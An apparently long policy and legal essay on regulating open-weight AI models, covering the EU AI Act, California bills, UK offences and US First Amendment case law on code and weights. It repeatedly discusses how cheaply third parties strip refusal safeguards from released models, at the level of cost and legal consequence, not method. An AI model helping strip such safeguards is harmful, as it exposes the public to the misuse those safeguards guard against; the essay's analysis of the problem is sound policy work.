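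The EU AI Act exempts providers of open models from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, supplying documentation to companies that build on the model and, for foreign firms, appointing a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not depend on how easily someone can remove the model's safeguards, and in one respect it rewards developers for allowing their removal. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that the licence must let anyone alter the model freely. A licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, if the restriction is proportionate. But a licence that forbade people to remove the model's refusals would seem to restrict modification and so lose the exemption.

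The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model whose capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced ones. A provider can contest the classification by arguing that its model lacks those capabilities. The provider of a model in this class must test it adversarially, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not the weights are public.

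The EU published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to help providers meet these duties. Its safety chapter calls for developers of systemic-risk models to build safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks. *Beyond the Binary* adds that the Code encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the companies that use the model, because developers can do little to monitor an open model after release.

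The Code recognises the problem but doesn't say how strong an attack the safeguards must withstand. Under a strict reading, few developers could publish a very capable model, since testers can undo nearly all refusals cheaply. If the Code is read leniently, good documentation and a frank warning might be enough. Developers who don't sign the Code can show compliance in other ways, and the Commission decides whether those are adequate.

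### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under EU rules, someone who modifies a model can also become its provider, but the European Commission says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

Removing safeguards takes far less computing than that. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10^24. SB 1047 paired 10^26 operations with $100 million, and at that rate a modification of this size would cost about $3.3 million. Computing has probably become cheaper since then, but even $1 million would be about 500 times the estimated cost of Hadetskyi and colleagues' entire project, which altered 24 models.

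The Commission's principle supports the opposite conclusion, because removing refusals can change a model's risk a great deal with very little computing. The one-third figure is only indicative and the guidelines aren't binding, so the Commission could in theory treat a conversion that uses little computing as significant. Its FAQ doesn't suggest that it would, and tells developers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers.

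The Commission sensibly bases the figure on the idea that the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that the provider can foresee small and common modifications, and should deal with them before release. That puts the duty on the only party who can still decide not to publish. But if the original model is below the systemic-risk level, neither its developer nor the person who removes its safeguards has a duty to assess the danger. The website that hosts the altered version isn't the provider either. A hobbyist who alters a model may be outside the rules anyway, since the rules apply to models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity".

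### The ban on nudification systems

According to the European Commission, an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which produce sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Releasing a system under an open licence doesn't exempt it from the ban. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025), the Act's exemption for open-source AI systems doesn't extend to systems under Article 5, which lists the prohibited practices.

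The ban probably doesn't cover a general image model merely because somebody could adapt it. Article 5 deals with AI systems, such as apps, while a separate chapter of the Act regulates the underlying general-purpose models through rules on documentation, copyright and systemic risk. On this reading, the ban applies to a person who builds an open model into a nudification app but not to the developer who published the weights. A developer that also runs its own public image generator is more exposed, because the generator is a system. The distinction is like that between a finished gun and a block of metal, although adapting an open model may take only a few hours of fine-tuning.

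### One release under each rule

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue spends $200 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 computing operations. It gives the model ordinary refusal training and publishes the weights. Someone outside the company then removes the refusals for $1,500 and posts the modified model.

| Rule | The company | The stranger |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Would have had to assess modified versions before release | No duties |
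| SB 53 | Must publish its safety framework and a summary of catastrophic risks | No duties |
| EU AI Act | Must evaluate and reduce systemic risks | Not a provider |
| US voluntary review | Apparently outside it | Outside it |

If the same company had used only 5 × 10^24 operations, neither California text would have applied, and the EU would have exempted it from much of the paperwork unless the Commission designated the model. The amount of computing tracks danger only roughly, as Newsom complained, because better training methods produce more capable models from the same computing. This weakens the case for applying lighter rules below a computing threshold.

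### Testing every release without its safeguards

A legislature could avoid arguing about what "readily" means by assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards from every open model. Developers would have to test a version without safeguards and use the result to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI did this voluntarily in 2025, when it fine-tuned gpt-oss to make it as dangerous as it could. According to *Beyond the Binary*, OpenAI had promised to test the model against its own Preparedness Framework, and then delayed the release on safety grounds.

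The voluntary version is weak because it binds only companies that choose it. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts Anthropic, which flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for weapons of mass destruction, with DeepSeek, whose open model R1 scored higher on general benchmarks in July 2025. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than Opus 4, but no common standard required DeepSeek to find out whether it was.

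As a legal duty, the approach is simpler than a conversion test, because nobody has to measure how long a conversion takes or decide how skilled the converter should be. It also covers base models without special wording.

Testing a model with its safeguards removed gives developers no credit for safeguards that last, and it doesn't settle the question of cost. A tester can strip only the refusals, or can also train the model in biology, as OpenAI did. A model trained on filtered data could pass the first test and fail the second. The law would have to set a budget for how much extra training the tester should attempt.

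A stricter proposal would make both tests unnecessary for the most capable models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would keep the weights of its top tier unpublished and give vetted organisations access that can be recorded and revoked. This avoids the problem of conversion but gives up most of what makes open weights useful, such as running a model privately. It also needs other countries to agree, because the restriction achieves little if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model.

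### Regulating the people who convert models

California and the EU don't regulate ordinary converters, the people who turn open models into unsafe versions. A law could forbid people to publish converted versions of dangerous models. It would mainly affect a fairly small group, since a few accounts publish a large share of the altered models on Hugging Face. The original developers could still publish their models.

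MacCarthy argues that a ban could be enforced through the sites that host weights and the cloud companies that run them, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He quotes the AI writer Tony Peng, who takes the opposing view that a US ban would stop only legitimate American companies, while bad actors abroad would still download the weights. Both are partly right, since a ban would stop many casual users but not a determined criminal.

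The law would also need to consider the intent of the person converting the model. *Beyond the Binary* cites research showing that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose. A clinic shouldn't be guilty of an offence just because training a model on medical notes made it refuse fewer requests. A ban would need to exempt lawful uses of converted models, such as security testing.

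Simply lowering the EU's one-third threshold would be a clumsy way to do this. A hobbyist who became the provider of a systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Few hobbyists could do this, so the duties would in effect be a ban.

A rule about converters would still need a capability test, or the regulator would end up prosecuting people for uncensoring harmless small models.

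### Banning tools made for a crime

The British government introduced an offence in its Crime and Policing Bill in 2025 that covers AI tools "made or adapted" for creating child sexual abuse images. It applies to people who make, possess or supply such a tool. The offence deals with one use of AI, not with open weights in general, and *Beyond the Binary* noted in the same year that Britain had no framework aimed at advanced open-weight models.

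"Made or adapted" is much narrower than "may readily be converted". It covers a model that has been fine-tuned to produce abuse images, but not a general image model just because someone could fine-tune it to do so. The developer of the general model can therefore publish it without assessing how much work the conversion would take.

The approach suits this crime because the images themselves are illegal, and a tool specially adapted to produce them has almost no innocent use. It is harder to apply to hacking, because a model trained to break into networks may belong to a criminal or to a company that tests its clients' defences, and the weights could be identical. Prosecutors would have to rely on advertising, messages or how the owner used the model to tell them apart. The approach is harder still to apply to a model with all its refusals removed, since it will help with crimes but nobody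 adapted it for any particular one.

| Approach | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion test | Models that someone can make dangerous within a set budget | Models that become cheap to convert after release |
| Testing every release without safeguards | Dangerous knowledge in the weights, including in base models | The value of safeguards that last |
| Rules for converters and distributors | Public sharing of converted models | Private conversion, and anonymous or foreign uploads |
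| Offence for tools with a criminal purpose | Models that someone has adapted for a particular crime | General models without refusals |

The approaches differ most in how they treat a criminal who downloads a capable general model and removes its refusals in secret. A rule about distribution does not apply to him, and the purpose offence applies only if the police find the file and can show what he adapted it for. Only a duty on the developer before release could have kept the model from him, but such a duty is hard to enforce against a foreign developer that ignores it. A government can then act only against the sites that host the weights, the companies that run them and the people who misuse them.

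## Could an American rule on model weights survive in court?

A federal agency that tried to regulate readily convertible AI models today would probably lose in court, because Congress has not passed an AI law with conversion wording like that in the Gun Control Act. If it did, developers would probably challenge the law under the First Amendment. Courts have long treated some computer code as speech, but they may not treat model weights the same way.

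### Which agency has the power?

ATF's 2022 rule interpreted a statute that already contained the phrase "may readily be converted". The closest federal wording for AI was "could be easily modified", in the executive order that President Trump rescinded in 2025. An executive order can't give an agency powers over private companies beyond those a statute provides. In July 2026 the government was still debating new AI rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

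The Commerce Department's control over software exports is probably the most useful existing power. In the 1990s, the department's rules treated posting encryption software on the internet as an export unless the publisher took steps to keep foreigners out. The same approach could cover weights on Hugging Face. But *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that US export controls exempted published weights in January 2025. Export law also fits the problem poorly, since it mainly regulates where a model goes.

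An agency could instead try to infer the power from a general statute, such as one on dangerous products. Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now use independent judgment about what a federal statute means, as the Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) explains. The agency would have to persuade a judge that the statute covers model weights, and that it does so because of what other people could turn them into.

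The Supreme Court's ruling in *VanDerStok* nine months later shows why the agency would struggle. ATF's statute mentioned conversion, but ATF still needed support from other parts of the Act and from its own past practice to win on unfinished frames. An AI agency would have none of these. Judges also expect clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance.

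Congress could solve this by using the word "readily" and telling an agency to define it. The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024) quotes the passage in *Loper Bright* that still allows this. A statute can expressly let an agency define a term or fill in details, or it can use a flexible word such as "reasonable". An agency might argue that "readily" is flexible enough on its own, but an express delegation would be safer. Even an express delegation would not cure vagueness, which was ATF's problem in Texas.

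*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies. A state legislature could write a conversion rule itself, but the First Amendment binds the states too.

### How source code became speech

Courts apply different tests to laws that restrict speech. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and fits that interest closely. Under intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to pass, the interest need only be important and unrelated to suppressing speech, and the law must not restrict speech more than it needs to. If a law doesn't restrict speech at all, the government usually needs only a rational reason for it.

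The first of the leading cases on code began when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, developed an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read. Other software translates source code into object code, which a computer can run. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition that he needed a licence to export.

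In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a divided Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Bernstein, finding that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that it was regulating only what the code does, but the panel rejected the idea that even "one drop" of functionality removes all constitutional protection. It held the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had "boundless discretion" and no deadline once they referred an application to the President, and applicants couldn't challenge a refusal in court.

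The panel gave no opinion on object code. Its decision also lost its legal force that September, when the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) so that more judges could rehear the case. The two sides settled before the rehearing.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code, but said an electronic copy would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A court considers what the code does at the next step, when it decides whether the government may restrict it. The judges described intermediate scrutiny, under which the government must prove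 that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them. They sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

A court can accept that code is speech and still uphold a ban on distributing it. The Second Circuit did so in the influential *Corley* (2001), a case about software that unlocked encrypted DVDs, as the Third Circuit recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through source code and even object code, but held that a person's commands to a computer are never protected speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the ban, because the ban targeted what the software could do.

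### The New Jersey gun-file case

Defense Distributed, which won the Texas ruling against ATF, also publishes files that let people make an untraceable plastic pistol with a 3D printer. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give someone digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part if that person is in the state and unlicensed. The company and the Second Amendment Foundation sued, arguing that all computer code is protected speech.

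On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, unanimously ruled against them. Judge Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but that a court can't assume it does, because code is inherently functional. Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose, use or intent, isn't covered. She rejected the Sixth Circuit's comparison of source code to a musical score, because a score is always expressive and can't perform a task merely by being written. She also noted that robbing a bank would teach people how to rob banks, but that nobody has a free-speech right to do it.

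The opinion tells courts to consider:

- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating through it, and with whom
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

The claim failed because the complaint didn't supply this information. It listed file formats, but not which files the law covered, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. It said only that the files expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter". The plaintiffs declined the trial judge's invitation to add details. The Third Circuit therefore never decided whether files for printing guns are speech. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of protecting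 their code, depending on how expressive judges find it.

The plaintiffs also argued that "may be used" is too vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. The judges replied that whether a file can program a printer is a question of fact, even if the answer is sometimes hard to prove. That reasoning would help defend a rule on weights that specifies a test, because whether testers reached a given score for $10,000 is also a question of fact. It would help less if the rule used only the word "readily", which doesn't specify how much work a conversion can take and still count.

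### The petition to the Supreme Court

Defense Distributed and the foundation asked the Supreme Court on 10 August 2026 to review the decision. Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) asks first whether the New Jersey court should have sent the case back to Texas, where it began, and second whether the First Amendment covers code simply because it communicates something, "without more", or only when there is extra evidence of expression. They argue that the Third Circuit's approach conflicts with the Sixth Circuit's, and that a federal court in Florida adopted the new approach about two weeks later.

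The two courts do disagree, but the petition's claim that the case is "an unusually clean vehicle" for settling the disagreement is doubtful. The plaintiffs refused to explain their files, so the justices would have to choose a rule for code without knowing much about the code in this case.

New Jersey at first waived its right to respond in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), No. 26-184. The Supreme Court asked for a response anyway on 24 September, which suggests that at least one justice was interested. The state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. In early December the docket showed no decision on whether to hear the case.

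### Are model weights speech?

Civil-liberties groups raised the free-speech problem early. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT 2024) told NTIA that the First Amendment might require the government to tailor its policies on open models.

The files are the best evidence against protecting weights as speech. Bernstein's source code filled fewer than four printed pages and could be read by a trained programmer, while Kimi K2's weights take up more than 1.1 terabytes. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use weights to make a machine produce answers, not to express ideas to each other. Even an expert has to run a model or analyse it with other software to learn what it does.

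Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. A restriction on weights could violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models, just as the government can't ban a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. Intermediate scrutiny would also apply if somebody published weights as a protest against regulation. Otherwise, on this view, a rule on distributing weights would need only a rational basis.

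Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He argues that a language model's weights are data representing an enormous collection of speech that people chose and arranged. The Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. People can't read weights directly, but they can't read the etchings on a CD-ROM either, and the First Amendment protects music that states no idea. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC's, so the weights carry a point of view. Paradis concludes that laws targeting the size, development or distribution of language models should face strict scrutiny.

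Paradis is right that an unreadable file can contain speech. But unlike a disc player, which reproduces what somebody recorded, a model produces text that nobody wrote. Paradis also concedes that weights generally don't convey a particular idea as a sentence does. Rozenshtein's position fits the Third Circuit's questions better too, because weights resemble object code, people mostly run them, and their main purpose is to perform a function.

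A challenger would therefore need to choose its plaintiff carefully. A company that releases a general-purpose model would have trouble showing that it communicates through the weights. A university researcher who publishes a small model so that colleagues can study how its refusals work would have a better claim, because such researchers share findings partly through the weights. Rozenshtein would probably answer with law professor Orin Kerr's example that a padlock isn't speech, even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain how it works.

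Developers could also argue that the First Amendment protects a model's output. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) warns that if courts don't treat a language model's answers as free expression, the government could dictate what models can and must say. A conversion test scores a model's answers on chosen subjects, so a developer could call it a content-based rule. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that AI output is generally not protected human expression. It predicts that courts will apply a deferential test, often intermediate scrutiny, and uphold rules on models with hazardous capabilities.

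| Reasoning | Does it cover model weights? | Test for the government |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* | Undecided, since weights resemble object code | If covered, strict limits on licensing |
| *Junger* | Perhaps, if experts exchange ideas through them | Intermediate scrutiny |
| *Corley* | Perhaps, between programmers | Intermediate scrutiny |
| Third Circuit | Only with evidence of expressive use | None under the First Amendment without that evidence |
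| Rozenshtein | Usually not | Usually a rational reason |
| Paradis | Yes, for language models | Strict scrutiny |

A tool for removing safeguards could be easier to defend as speech than the model it alters, because programmers can read the tool's source code. *Corley* suggests that a ban on such tools could still survive if it targeted what they do.

### How a ban or a licence would fare

Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would have to show that banning a model's release actually reduces harm. The low cost of removing safeguards would help its case, because it shows that a model's refusals offer little protection. But a judge could reasonably ask what blocking one model achieves when people can already download a more capable one, which would make the model's added risk a legal question.

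Strict scrutiny would be harder to meet, though Paradis notes that the government has sometimes met it in national security cases. Preventing a biological attack is surely a compelling interest. The developer would reply that testing or a staged release could serve the same interest while restricting less speech.

If weights are speech, a law that required official approval before release would also face the objections to licensing raised in *Bernstein*. Fixed limits on money, time and skill would restrain officials much better than a list of factors to weigh. The law would also need a short deadline for each decision and quick review by a judge.

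Paradis's argument is strongest against a requirement to filter training data, because the government would be telling a company which texts to leave out of its collection, and that is close to editing.

### What testing duties would avoid

Congress could avoid most of these problems by regulating what developers do before release. Suppose a statute required the developer of a large open-weight model to test a converted version and keep the results, but allowed release whatever the results. No agency would have to infer its authority, and nobody would need permission to publish. Whether weights are speech would matter much less, because the law wouldn't stop anyone from sharing them.

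Requiring the developer to report the results would raise a different free-speech issue, because the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people speak. Courts used to be fairly lenient towards laws requiring businesses to disclose facts, but according to an article in Lawfare, a 2018 Supreme Court decision about crisis pregnancy centres made that approach less certain. LawAI, a legal research institute, describes a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI to AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. The trial judge refused to block the law for now, but he examined it more closely than courts traditionally examine such laws and warned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits".

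A requirement to report test results privately to a regulator might be easier to defend than a requirement to publish them, although the law would still be compelling a statement. A testing duty that applied to "readily convertible" models without defining the term could also still be challenged as vague. If a bad result led to a ban on release, the developer could raise all the arguments about speech again.

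Laws against harmful acts largely avoid the dispute over weights. The Third Circuit observed that laws against distributing ransomware aren't unconstitutional just because they restrict programmers. Using a converted model to break into a hospital's network is a crime whether or not the weights are speech, but prosecutors can act only after an attack or attempted attack.
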